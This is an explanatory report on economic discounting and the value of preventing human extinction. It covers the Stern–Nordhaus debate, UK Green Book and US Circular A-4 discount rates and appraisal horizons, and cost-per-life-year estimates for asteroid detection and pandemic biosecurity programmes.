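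The carbon prices that Dasgupta reports suggest that δ, the rate of pure time preference, explains more of the gap between Nordhaus's and Stern's estimates than η does. In the then-current version of his model, Nordhaus used a δ that began at 3 per cent and fell to about 1 per cent over 300 years. He estimated the damage from a ton of carbon at $13, while Stern's team put it at $310. Using Stern's δ in Nordhaus's model raised its estimate to about $150. Both men had set η at 1, so the difference in δ accounts for a factor of about 12, and all the other differences between the models account for a factor of about 2.

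A higher η can weaken or strengthen the case for climate policy. It gives less value to money that goes to people richer than us and more to money that goes to people poorer than us. As Dasgupta says, the result depends on whether the risk of disaster outweighs expected growth, and he criticises Stern's team for not exploring this.

A small example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose η is 2 and growth of 2 per cent a year will almost certainly make people 7.4 times as rich in a century as they are today. An extra pound would then be worth a 55th as much to them as to us. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that they will be half as rich as we are, which would make the pound worth four times as much to them as to us. That unlikely future contributes 0.04 to the pound's expected value, more than twice the 0.018 contributed by the likely one.

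Weitzman builds his own case for climate policy on this kind of risk. He treats spending to cut emissions as insurance against a small chance of ruin, and expects the extreme possibilities to matter more than the central forecast. On that view, Stern may have reached a defensible conclusion through poor reasoning. But Weitzman's argument applies only if there are survivors, because it depends on how much an extra pound would help people in a ruined world. Valuing a reduction in extinction risk means going back to counting the lives lost.

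### Market returns and Stern's replies

Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate ignored the returns people can earn. If ordinary investments yield 6 per cent a year, a pound put into them becomes about £400 in a century, while a pound spent on a climate project that yields 1.4 per cent becomes £4. He argued that our descendants would be better off if we invested in factories and education first and used the proceeds to deal with the climate later. Based on his models, Nordhaus therefore recommends modest controls on carbon at the start and tighter ones over time.

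The argument assumes that someone will make the investment, that the proceeds will reach the people who suffer the damage, and that money can make up for it. Stern has especially challenged the last assumption, arguing that a single market return cannot settle a question in which lives and the physical environment are at stake as well as consumption. Weitzman is much more sympathetic to market rates, but he also describes climate catastrophe as something that ordinary savings can hardly compensate for. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to spend the savings, however large they were.

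Market behaviour is also doubtful evidence about pure time preference. Weitzman calls Stern's near-zero δ a "decidedly minority paternalistic view" because it overrides the impatience that people show when they save and invest. But someone who prefers a holiday this year to one in ten years' time is choosing between two times in their own life. We cannot infer from that preference how much weight to give a stranger in 2126, who takes no part in today's markets.

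Stern and three of his colleagues answered their critics in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007). They say that the case for action never rested on the PAGE model, which they describe as a supplement to a detailed survey of the physical effects on water, food, health and land. They would accept a cost of about 1 per cent of GDP to avoid most of those effects. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so delay makes any given target more expensive. They say it was already too late to stabilise below 450 parts per million at reasonable cost, and that another ten or twenty years of delay would put 550 out of reach too. They accept that reasonable people can differ on ethics, but deny that "any old assumption will do".

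This reply has some force as a defence of acting on climate change. Even Yohe, whose table badly undermined the Review's headline figures, thought the need for prompt action "undeniable" because of the chance of passing dangerous temperatures, which can be assessed without a discount rate. But the reply does not justify the figures. Weitzman complains that the Review used a formal model without committing to it, which left others unable to trace how its recommendations followed from its assumptions.

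The Review also had problems on the cost side. Yohe points out that Stern's team compared damage over an unlimited future with the cost of cutting emissions up to 2050, and measured the two in different units. The team also gave the impression that the spending would prevent all the damage, although a limit of 550 parts per million could still allow between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. Dietz and colleagues estimate that stabilising between 450 and 550 parts per million would remove more than 90 per cent of the cost of the damage. In either case, if benefits are counted over an unlimited horizon, costs should be too.

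### Other ways a policy can stop mattering

Events other than extinction could also make today's climate policy irrelevant. For example, someone might invent a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which would make past emissions matter much less. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, argues that the reasoning behind Stern's 0.1 per cent applies to all such events. He notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng moves directly from the uncertainty of future well-being to the small probability of extinction, as if extinction were the only source of that uncertainty.

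His rule allows an analyst to discount for an event if it lies outside the model and if, once it has happened, the later outcome is equally good whichever policy we chose. The discount is then the probability of the event. If carbon removal, or any other event that meets these conditions, had a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving each year, adding that to the 0.1 per cent for extinction would reduce the weight of a benefit a century away from 90 per cent to 55 per cent. The UK Treasury's allowance for catastrophic risk, at 1 per cent a year, is also higher than Stern's.

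For a programme to prevent extinction, the second condition excludes far more. Suppose an asteroid would strike in 20 years, and each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody else builds a defence that makes ours unnecessary. The chance that ours is still needed when the asteroid arrives is about 90 per cent. If it is needed and it works, every later year of human life depends on it, and no later invention can change that. The 0.5 per cent should therefore apply for 20 years and then stop, after which the only events that satisfy the rule are extinctions from other causes. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the programme saves about 890 expected life-years per person. Applying the extra 0.5 per cent for ever would cut that to about 150.

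Some philosophers reject this approach. Simon Caney, who writes about climate change and human rights, holds that a risk of serious harm calls for the same action whether its probability is 85 or 100 per cent. Mintz-Woo disagrees. Caney's position would be hard to accept for very small probabilities, because a one-in-a-million threat would deserve as much effort as a certain one. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen make a narrower objection, that analysts should discount for improbability and not for time. Mintz-Woo replies that analysts don't have to choose between the two, because a probability that falls steadily over time can be written as a discount rate.

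### Should later well-being count for less?

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments showed a weakness of the imagination. Parfit also argued against such discounting, by comparing time with distance. Nobody thinks that a broken leg matters less because it happens 5,000 miles away. We may have stronger duties to people near us, or know less about those far away, but neither makes the injury itself less bad. Parfit sees no reason to treat a broken leg in 200 years differently.

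High rates applied over long periods also have consequences that are hard to accept. At 3 per cent, one death today outweighs 3 million similar deaths in 500 years. A defender of pure time preference can choose a lower rate, but even at 1 per cent, one death today outweighs 148 deaths in 500 years. The problem arises even when the choice requires no sacrifice from us. If a buried waste container will leak in either 2126 or 2226 and harm equally many people, a δ of 1 per cent makes the earlier leak 2.7 times as bad. That preference seems hard to justify, since everyone affected lives after we are dead.

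The case against a zero discount rate is partly mathematical. Suppose one society has well-being of 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on forever, and another has 1, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Both totals are infinite. The first society leads by 2 to 1 after one year, the second leads by 3 to 2 after two years, and the lead keeps alternating. Without discounting, there is no obvious way to say which is better. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in the 1960s that if a ranking of such endless streams satisfies certain plausible conditions, it must give later well-being less weight. Mintz-Woo reports that the philosopher John Broome argues instead that if one of those conditions, continuity, forces us to discount, we should give up continuity.

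An extinction hazard removes much of the difficulty. If the hazard h is constant and above zero, the expected length of the future is 1/h years, and bounded well-being has a finite expected total. Mintz-Woo suggests that a small rate of this kind could meet Koopmans's requirement, though he acknowledges that this would apply an argument about risk to a problem that Koopmans posed under certainty. The approach also fails if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough to leave some chance that humanity lasts forever.

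Kenneth Arrow, another economist, was more troubled by how much people would have to sacrifice now under a zero rate. Suppose we could give up one unit of well-being so that everyone in each later year gained a hundredth of a unit, forever. Without discounting, the total gain would be infinite, so it would justify even a sacrifice a thousand times as large. At Stern's 0.1 per cent, the gain would be worth 10 units, which would still justify giving up nearly everything we could exchange on those terms. The exchange would stop being worthwhile only at rates above 1 per cent. Arrow accepted that treating generations alike was reasonable in itself, but thought no generation could be morally required to save so much.

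Mintz-Woo also fears that, without discounting, present people would become "slaves to the future", obliged to put humanity's chance of survival ahead of any care for one another. He considers a high rate just as unacceptable, because it makes the benefits of long-term projects negligible, and he hopes that a low rate based on probabilities will avoid both problems. It may do so over a century, but with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and no time horizon, the future still outweighs the present year by 1,000 to 1. A lower, more realistic hazard would make the ratio larger.

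Demandingness is a strange reason for thinking that later well-being matters less. As the philosopher Christian Tarsney has objected, helping the world's poorest people is also demanding, but few would conclude that a poor person's pain counts for less because relieving it is expensive. Mintz-Woo answers that the two demands differ enormously in size, since rich countries could end extreme poverty at modest cost, while obligations to people in the far future have no such limit. The difference is real, but it supports a limit on how much one generation must give up. Such a limit would protect people now without treating a harm in 2226 as less serious than one in 2126.

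When a fixed budget has to be divided between extinction risk and disease, the limit protects this year's patients rather than taxpayers, who pay the same either way. The patients lose if the money goes to the far future. One can believe that they have a special claim to help and still give every year of life equal weight. Putting that belief into δ would obscure it and would also change how the analyst compares one future century with another.

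### What economists and philosophers recommend

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting, most of them economists, for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The rates of pure time preference that the experts recommended for governments had an average of 1.1 per cent and a median of 0.5 per cent, and the most common answer was zero. The median recommendation for the overall rate on money was 2 per cent, which more than three quarters of the experts found acceptable.

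Despite the agreement about money, there is a large disagreement about life-years. With no time horizon and no extinction hazard, the average answer for δ gives a multiplier of 91, the median gives 200, and the most common answer gives a multiplier with no limit. Any hazard would narrow this range, and at Stern's 0.1 per cent the multipliers become 83, 167 and 1,000.

An analyst also cannot settle the matter by averaging the rates. Suppose one adviser recommends a δ of zero and another recommends 2 per cent. The average rate of 1 per cent gives a life-year 500 years away a weight of 0.7 per cent. Averaging the two advisers' weights instead gives 50 per cent, nearly all of it from the adviser who does not discount. At longer horizons, the average weight depends more on how many advisers recommend zero.

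The same group later put similar questions to philosophers. The title of the resulting paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), gives its main finding. The difference in reasons may not matter for climate policy, because a given discount rate on money leads to much the same path however it is derived. It does matter for extinction, because a 2 per cent rate that comes entirely from growth leaves later life-years at full weight, while one that comes entirely from pure time preference limits the value of the whole human future to 50 life-years per person.

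## The UK Green Book and US Circular A-4: official rates and horizons

The experts in Drupp's survey could each recommend their own discount rate, but civil servants have to use the one their government sets. In Britain it comes from the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging whether public spending is worth its cost. American agencies that write regulations follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The British government cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in October 2026. OMB replaced its rates of 3 and 7 per cent with a single rate of 2 per cent in 2023, but in 2025 President Trump ordered it to restore the old rates.

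### What the 3.5 per cent contained

The Green Book adds an allowance for catastrophe, L, to the Ramsey formula:

r = δ + L + ηg

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force until the October cut, sets out the values and the evidence for them.

| Part | Value | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | A 2018 review for the Treasury, which found 0 to 1% plausible |
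| Catastrophe allowance (L) | 1% | None |
| η | 1 | Estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | Past growth of 1.7 to 2.2%, depending on the period |

The Treasury chose the lowest of the three estimates of η. The highest would have raised the growth term from 2 per cent to 3 per cent and the total to 4.5 per cent.

For effects on health and life, the guidance omits the growth term, which leaves a rate of 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the discounted life-years at stake in extinction cannot exceed 67 per person. The catastrophe allowance makes up two thirds of the rate, so what it represents matters a great deal.

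### What the catastrophe allowance was meant to cover

HM Treasury describes the 1 per cent as a value for "the probability of catastrophic risk". If that catastrophe were extinction, the yearly risk would be ten times Stern's, and humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century under the survival formula.

The Treasury meant L to cover a broader and less severe set of risks. Its guidance describes L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because most projects bring larger benefits when incomes are high and an extra pound matters less to people. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom.

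*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) finds that L combines existential risk, the risk that individuals die, and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions nobody has specified. Only the existential part belongs in a count of life-years lost to extinction, because individual deaths do not shrink a population that births keep constant, and a project can become obsolete without anyone dying. If a tenth of L is extinction risk, the rate for life-years is 0.6 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent, and the life-years at stake rise from 67 to 167 per person.

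### The review of 2026

The Treasury commissioned Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, two British economists, to review the rate in December 2025. They reported the following June.

| Part | Before | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before L | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
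| L | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The rate was rounded up from 1.875 to 2 per cent after a comparison with the return on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey and other countries' rules. The new disaster adjustment lowers the rate because people have a reason to save more when the economy might collapse.

Freeman and Groom would keep L at 1 per cent but redefine it as purely a premium for projects that pay off mainly in good times. They would move obsolescence to the forecast of each project's benefits. L would then contain no allowance for extinction, so an analyst who wanted to discount life-years for the chance of extinction would have to estimate that chance separately.

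Freeman and Groom use the term "social insurance" for projects that do most of their good in bad times, such as pandemic preparedness and the prevention of very large terrorist attacks. For these they recommend an L of −0.5 per cent, which makes the rate 1.5 per cent. The reasoning resembles Weitzman's case for climate policy as insurance and, like his, applies to a pandemic that leaves survivors in a damaged economy but not to extinction. Preventing extinction fits better among the very large projects for which Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard rate and recommend an explicit analysis of how the project changes people's welfare.

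The Treasury announced the cut to 3 per cent on 4 September (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The reviewers' rates for social insurance and for years beyond 30 appear below as recommendations, not Treasury policy.

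One recommendation is to abolish the separate health rate of 1.5 per cent. Analysts would convert health into money, increase the value of health by perhaps 2 per cent a year, and discount the result like any other benefit. At the old discount rate of 3.5 per cent, this would make almost no difference, because the net rate on a year of life would still be about 1.5 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the net rate would fall to about 1 per cent.

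### Why the rate falls with time

The Green Book has used lower rates for the distant future since 2003, based on an argument Weitzman published in 1998. Because nobody knows the right discount rate, he took an average, as in the earlier example of the two advisers. He averaged the discount factors, which are the weights that the possible rates give to a particular year, rather than the rates themselves.

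Suppose the right rate is either r₁ or r₂, with equal probability, and whichever it is will stay right forever. The expected present value of £1 in year t is

½[1/(1 + r₁)^t + 1/(1 + r₂)^t]

The equivalent rate is the constant rate R for which 1/(1 + R)^t equals this average. With rates of 1 and 7 per cent, R falls steadily as t grows.

| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent rate | Factor at 4% |
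|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% | 0.676 |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.0012 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 0.020 |
| 300 | 0.051 | 0.0000000015 | 0.025 | 1.2% | 0.0000078 |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, using the 4 per cent average is a tolerable shortcut over ten years but severely undervalues benefits 300 years away. A benefit of £1 million in 300 years is worth about £25,000 today if we average the two discount factors, but less than £8 if we discount at 4 per cent. After a century, the 7 per cent case contributes only 0.3 per cent of the expected present value, so the equivalent single rate falls towards 1 per cent as the horizon lengthens.

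The equivalent rate in the table covers the period from now until year t. The Green Book instead lists the rate for each additional year of delay, which economists call a forward rate. In the example, the forward rate is 3.9 per cent for the first year, 3.2 per cent for the tenth and 1.02 per cent for the hundredth.

The result depends on the uncertainty being permanent. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, with 1 and 7 per cent always equally likely, each year would multiply the expected discount factor by 0.962, which is a constant rate of 3.9 per cent. When Freeman and Groom fitted models to British consumption from 1830 to 2025, ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too brief to make the rate fall much. They found a substantial decline only when they allowed for the possibility that the economy settles into a long era of slow growth. On that basis, the rate should fall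 by 0.75 percentage points over a century, less than in the Treasury's existing schedule, which is based on old models and American interest rates.

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a similar argument seems to support the opposite conclusion. £1 invested for a century grows to £2.70 at 1 per cent or £868 at 7 per cent. The average is £435, equivalent to a steady return of 6.3 per cent, and over longer periods the equivalent return approaches 7 per cent. On this reasoning, distant benefits should be discounted at close to the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman later resolved the conflict. Both averages treat a pound as equally valuable whichever rate turns out to be right, but people would save and consume differently in the two cases, so the value of a pound to them would differ. Once the calculation allows for that, the long-run rate again approaches the lowest possible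 rate.

The discount rates that applied before October 2026 are listed below beside the reviewers' proposals. The rates for years after 125 come from the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026).

| Years ahead | Money | Health and life | Review: standard | Review: social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 1.29% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
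| 126–200 | 2% | 0.86% | no standard rate | no standard rate |
| 201–300 | 1.5% | 0.64% | no standard rate | no standard rate |
| 301 onwards | 1% | 0.43% | no standard rate | no standard rate |

The health column is the money column multiplied by 1.5/3.5, so the health rate falls in proportion to the money rate, even though uncertainty about economic growth is no reason to change the weight of a year of life. Uncertainty about the extinction hazard would be a reason, and averaging over possible hazards requires only ordinary probability, with no theory of saving. If the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent, humanity has a 45 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A known hazard of about 0.5 per cent, the average of the two, would imply a 0.6 per cent chance.

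With no time horizon, the declining schedule of health discount rates raises the life-years at stake from 67 per person to about 93. The increase is modest because the rate never falls below 0.43 per cent.

The Treasury also required any project lasting more than 50 years to be tested without pure time preference (δ), citing Stern's view that impatience cannot justify large, irreversible transfers from the future to the present. Removing δ cuts the discount rate for money to 3 per cent for the first 30 years and raises the weight of a benefit 200 years away from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. Freeman and Groom would drop the test and report a single discounted result alongside the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that ministers can consider fairness between generations separately.

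### How far ahead a British appraisal looks

These rates apply only to the years an analysis covers. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) sets a horizon of 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings, and 10 for regulations and nearly everything else. If a proposal has important effects after 60 years, officials must agree a longer period with the Treasury. The Green Book's examples are vaccination programmes, nuclear waste storage, research and development, and measures against climate change.

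The choice of horizon affects the value of preventing extinction more than the falling schedule of discount rates does. At the health rates in the table, each person in a constant population accounts for 9 discounted life-years over a 10-year horizon, 40 over 60 years and 93 with no limit. The default horizon for a regulation to make dangerous research safer would be the shortest of these, 10 years. Even if the regulation prevented a catastrophe in its second year, a 10-year appraisal would leave out most of the remaining lives of people already born.

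The Green Book also tells officials to consider effects on UK society, with an exception for foreign aid. The UK has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so counting only them divides the loss from extinction by more than 100. This is a larger reduction than shortening an unlimited horizon to 10 years.

### Circular A-4 since 2003

In September 2003, OMB issued Circular A-4, which told agencies to report their results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The 7 per cent rate was OMB's estimate of the average annual return on private capital before tax, and was for regulations that mainly displace investment. The 3 per cent rate was for regulations that mainly affect consumption, and came from the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years.

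Since both rates are market returns, they cannot be separated into impatience, growth and risk as the British rate can. American agencies nevertheless apply them to health as well as money. OMB accepted that lives cannot be invested, but reasoned that the resources used to save lives today could be invested to save more lives later. This is close to Keeler and Cretin's argument, and it means life-years are discounted at a rate that includes the returns on factories and offices. At 7 per cent with no horizon, only 14 discounted life-years per person are at stake in extinction, compared with 13 for someone now alive who has 40 years left, so all later generations add about 6 per cent.

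For effects across generations, the 2003 circular lets agencies add a test at a lower rate, provided it is above zero, and mentions estimates between 1 and 3 per cent. Agencies must still report results at 3 and 7 per cent. The circular allows the lower rate partly because the impatience people show in their own lives may be a poor guide to choices between their welfare and their descendants'. It also gives uncertainty about the right rate as a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. OMB set no standard number of years for the analysis, but asked for a period long enough to include all the significant costs and benefits.

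In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB replaced the two rates with a single rate of 2 per cent, mainly because returns on government bonds had fallen. It accounted for displaced investment directly, by counting a dollar taken from investment as worth more than a dollar of consumption. For effects on distant generations, it provided rates that started at 2 per cent and declined over time, for much the same reasons Weitzman gave. Agencies still had to use a horizon long enough to capture the important effects.

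This version lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on deregulation that directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. An analyst who follows the reinstated circular in 2026 again reports results at 3 and 7 per cent, and may also use a lower rate for later generations.

### The same benefit under each rule

Under each rule, a benefit of fixed size that arrives in 10, 50 or 200 years has the following share of the weight it would have today.

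| Rule | 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK money, before October 2026 | 71% | 20% | 0.62% |
| UK health and life, before October 2026 | 86% | 50% | 11% |
| UK review, standard | 74% | 25% | 0.84%* |
| UK review, social insurance | 86% | 52% | 16%* |
| US 2003 text, 3% | 74% | 23% | 0.27% |
| US 2003 text, 7% | 51% | 3.4% | 0.00013% |
| US 2023 text, 2% | 82% | 37% | 1.9% |

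*Calculated with yearly compounding. An asterisk marks an extension of the last recommended rate beyond year 125, where Freeman and Groom would use no standard rate. The last row ignores the 2023 text's declining schedule, which would raise the figure for 200 years.*

At ten years, the choice of rule changes the weight by a factor of less than two. At 50 years, the proposed new British rate of 3 per cent and the American 3 per cent rate still give nearly the same weight, because the British rate would have been below 3 per cent for only 20 years. At 200 years, a health benefit has a weight of 11 per cent under the British rule and about one part in 750,000 under the American 7 per cent rule, so the British weight is more than 80,000 times as large. An American agency that used the option of a lower rate for later generations and chose 1 per cent would give the same benefit a weight of 14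 per cent. The circular would therefore allow it to publish two values for the same benefit, one about 100,000 times the other.

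## Asteroid and pandemic estimates that count all future generations

Unlike the official rules, three estimates published between 2007 and 2021 give later lives full weight and count them for a million years or more, which can justify spending money on extremely unlikely events. All three share one structure. Let C be the cost of a programme, p the probability of extinction that it removes, N the population, and M the number of years that count for each person. The cost of one expected life-year is then

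C/(pNM)

The part C/(pN) is the cost of preventing one expected death among the people alive when the catastrophe strikes. It depends on cost, risk and population, while everything to do with time is in M.

### Matheny's asteroid defence

Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) estimates the cost of a hypothetical system to find and deflect dangerous asteroids over the next century.

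| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the system | $20 billion |
| Probability of extinction removed | 1 in 2 million |
| Future population | 10 billion |
| Remaining lifespan of humanity | 1.6 million years |
| Life-years at stake | 16 quadrillion |
| Expected life-years saved | 8 billion |
| Cost per life-year | $2.50 |

A system that halved a one-in-a-million risk would reduce it by one in two million, the probability in the second row. The 1.6 million years is roughly how long *Homo erectus* lasted.

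If only the 10 billion people alive at the time counted, the system would prevent 5,000 expected deaths at $4 million each. Dividing $4 million by 1.6 million years gives $2.50 per life-year. Matheny gives all those years full weight because he thinks the usual reasons for discounting, such as impatience and rising incomes, do not apply to delaying extinction. Other choices change the answer as follows.

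| Years that count | Cost per life-year, threat immediate | Cost per life-year, threat spread over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million, undiscounted | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 1,000, undiscounted | $4,000 | $4,200 |
| All, at 0.1% | $4,000 | $4,200 |
| All, at 1% | $40,000 | $63,000 |
| All, at 3% | $120,000 | $380,000 |
| All, at 5% | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Present lives only, 40 years each, undiscounted | $100,000 | $100,000 |

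*Calculated from Matheny's cost, risk and population, with the whole cost falling at the start.*

The last column fits his example better because the system would guard against impacts at any time in the century. Discounting at 3 per cent then makes a life-year about 150,000 times as expensive. A life-year costs less when only present lives are counted than in the 3 per cent row, because the present-lives count does not discount for the wait.

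### Newberry's update

Matheny's system was hypothetical, but astronomers have been tracking asteroids in earnest since the mid-1990s. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) estimates what that search was worth before anyone knew that it would find nothing on course to hit the Earth. He puts the search's cost at about $600 million.

An asteroid at least 10 kilometres across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given century. Newberry assumes that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and uses 1 in 20 as a placeholder for the chance that early warning would avert the loss. The product of these three probabilities, about 1 in 3 billion, is the estimated reduction in extinction risk from the asteroid search.

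If humanity stays on Earth, Newberry expects around 100 trillion future lives, or 10 billion per century for a million years. On that assumption, the search cost $18,000 per expected life saved, or about $180 per life-year if each life lasts a century, which is 72 times Matheny's figure. The search removed 1,500 times less risk than Matheny's system would, cost 33 times less, and protected a future 1.6 times shorter. The difference in time horizon therefore explains hardly any of the gap between the two estimates, though both depend on a very long horizon.

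Newberry also calculates the benefit of finding asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across, which are about 300 times as likely to hit as larger ones but would probably leave survivors. Using a NASA estimate that such an impact would kill a quarter of the population, he gets a cost of $31,600 per life saved, without counting future generations. He regards this as a robust lower bound on the value of the search and the extinction figure as a tentative upper bound. The 1 in 20 placeholder affects both figures equally, so even a large error in it would not change how they compare.

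The same search provides both benefits, so we can add them. It saved about 19,000 expected lives from the smaller asteroids and 33,000 from the larger ones, at a combined cost of about $11,500 per life. On these numbers, future generations account for less than two thirds of the benefit, compared with more than 99.99 per cent in Matheny's calculation.

If humanity spreads through the Solar System, Newberry's total rises to 10²⁷ lives, and each dollar spent on the search saved about 500 million lives. Most of the increase comes from a larger population. In his scenario, the Solar System could hold a billion times as many people as the Earth and would last 10,000 times as long.

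The asteroid search has already removed most of the risk. Newberry estimates that the remaining work would cost $1.2 billion, or just under $1,800 per life if large asteroids threaten extinction and $75,000 per life if only the smaller impacts matter. These figures omit his earlier assumptions of a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 in 20 chance of averting it. Including both raises the first figure to $3.6 million, and including the 1 in 20 chance raises the second to $1.5 million. As many future lives are at stake as before, but the remaining chance of a large impact is a hundred times smaller and the work costs twice as much.

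### Engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, apply Matheny's method to disease. The programme they evaluate would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century of protection at $250 billion. They assume that the programme would cut the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent of its existing level, since anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would try to defeat medical defences.

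The size of the existing risk is the hard part, and they estimate it in three ways:

- At a conference in Oxford in 2008, participants gave a median chance of 2 per cent that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05 per cent for a natural one. The survey was informal, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the answers highly subjective.
- A risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from American laboratory accidents with dangerous pathogens at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to include other countries. They then assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary.
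- Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack or war less likely by a constant factor. For biological and chemical terrorism the factor is about three. Extending the pattern to 5 billion deaths, and assuming that a tenth of events that large lead to extinction, gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 700,000 from terrorism. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 1 in 2 million.

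| Source of the risk estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, undiscounted | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

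*Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results. They round the future to 10 quadrillion life-years, or a million years for each of 10 billion people.*

The highest risk estimate is 12,500 times the lowest, and the cost per life-year varies by the same factor. Without discounting, even the most expensive result is far below the $100,000 per healthy year that Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe as a reasonable price in rich countries. With discounting, only the survey's figures are below that price. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites the study as evidence that the case for biosecurity remains substantial "even after steep discounting". That is true in comparison with ordinary health spending only if one trusts the survey.

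The costs in the discounted columns also look too low, especially at 5 per cent. Raising a constant rate from 1 to 5 per cent should make future life-years five times as expensive, but the published cost becomes only 1.7 times as high. If spending and risk are both spread evenly over the century and both discounted, the survey's range becomes $1,250 to $50,000 at 1 per cent, about 1.6 times the published figures, and $6,250 to $250,000 at 5 per cent, nearly five times the published figures.

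Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the same $250 billion to compare extinction with smaller attacks. Reducing the risk of biological disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people once a century would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. Preventing extinction is at least 100 times cheaper per life-year without discounting. But their table leaves out ordinary pandemics, which are mainly what the programme would prevent. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people. Preventing a fifth of the expected deaths from one such pandemic per century would save 10 million lives, at about $500 per life-year if each victim loses 50 years. That is cheaper than the discounted figures for extinction, and it requires no assumption about distant generations.

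### How much comes from the horizon

Separating C/(pN) from M puts the three studies on the same footing.

| Estimate | Cost per death prevented | Years counted per person | Cost per life-year | Cost per life-year, present lives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | $4 million | 1.6 million | $2.50 | $100,000 |
| Newberry, extinction | $180 million | 1 million | $180 | $4.5 million |
| Newberry, smaller asteroids | $31,600 | 40 | $790 | $790 |
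| Pandemics, survey | $125,000 to $5 million | 1 million | $0.13 to $5 | $3,100 to $125,000 |
| Pandemics, laboratory research | $31 million to $1.6 billion | 1 million | $31 to $1,600 | $780,000 to $39 million |
| Pandemics, power law | $18 million to $50 million | 1 million | $18 to $50 | $450,000 to $1.3 million |

*Calculated from each study's inputs, without discounting. The last column allows 40 years per person.*

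Counting all future generations divides the cost in every extinction estimate by at least a million, whereas counting 40 years of life for people now alive divides it by 40. The longer horizon therefore makes the cost per life-year 25,000 to 40,000 times lower. It divides the cost by nearly the same amount in every estimate, so the differences between estimates come from risk and cost. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year for people now alive, assuming that $1 billion a year could lower this century's extinction risk from 1 to 0.99 per cent.

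*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) isolates the effect of the time horizon by keeping the risks and costs fixed and changing only the number of future lives.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Search for remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic programme | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
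| Bed nets against malaria | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

*Bed nets include only near-term benefits. The first row uses a cost of $71 million.*

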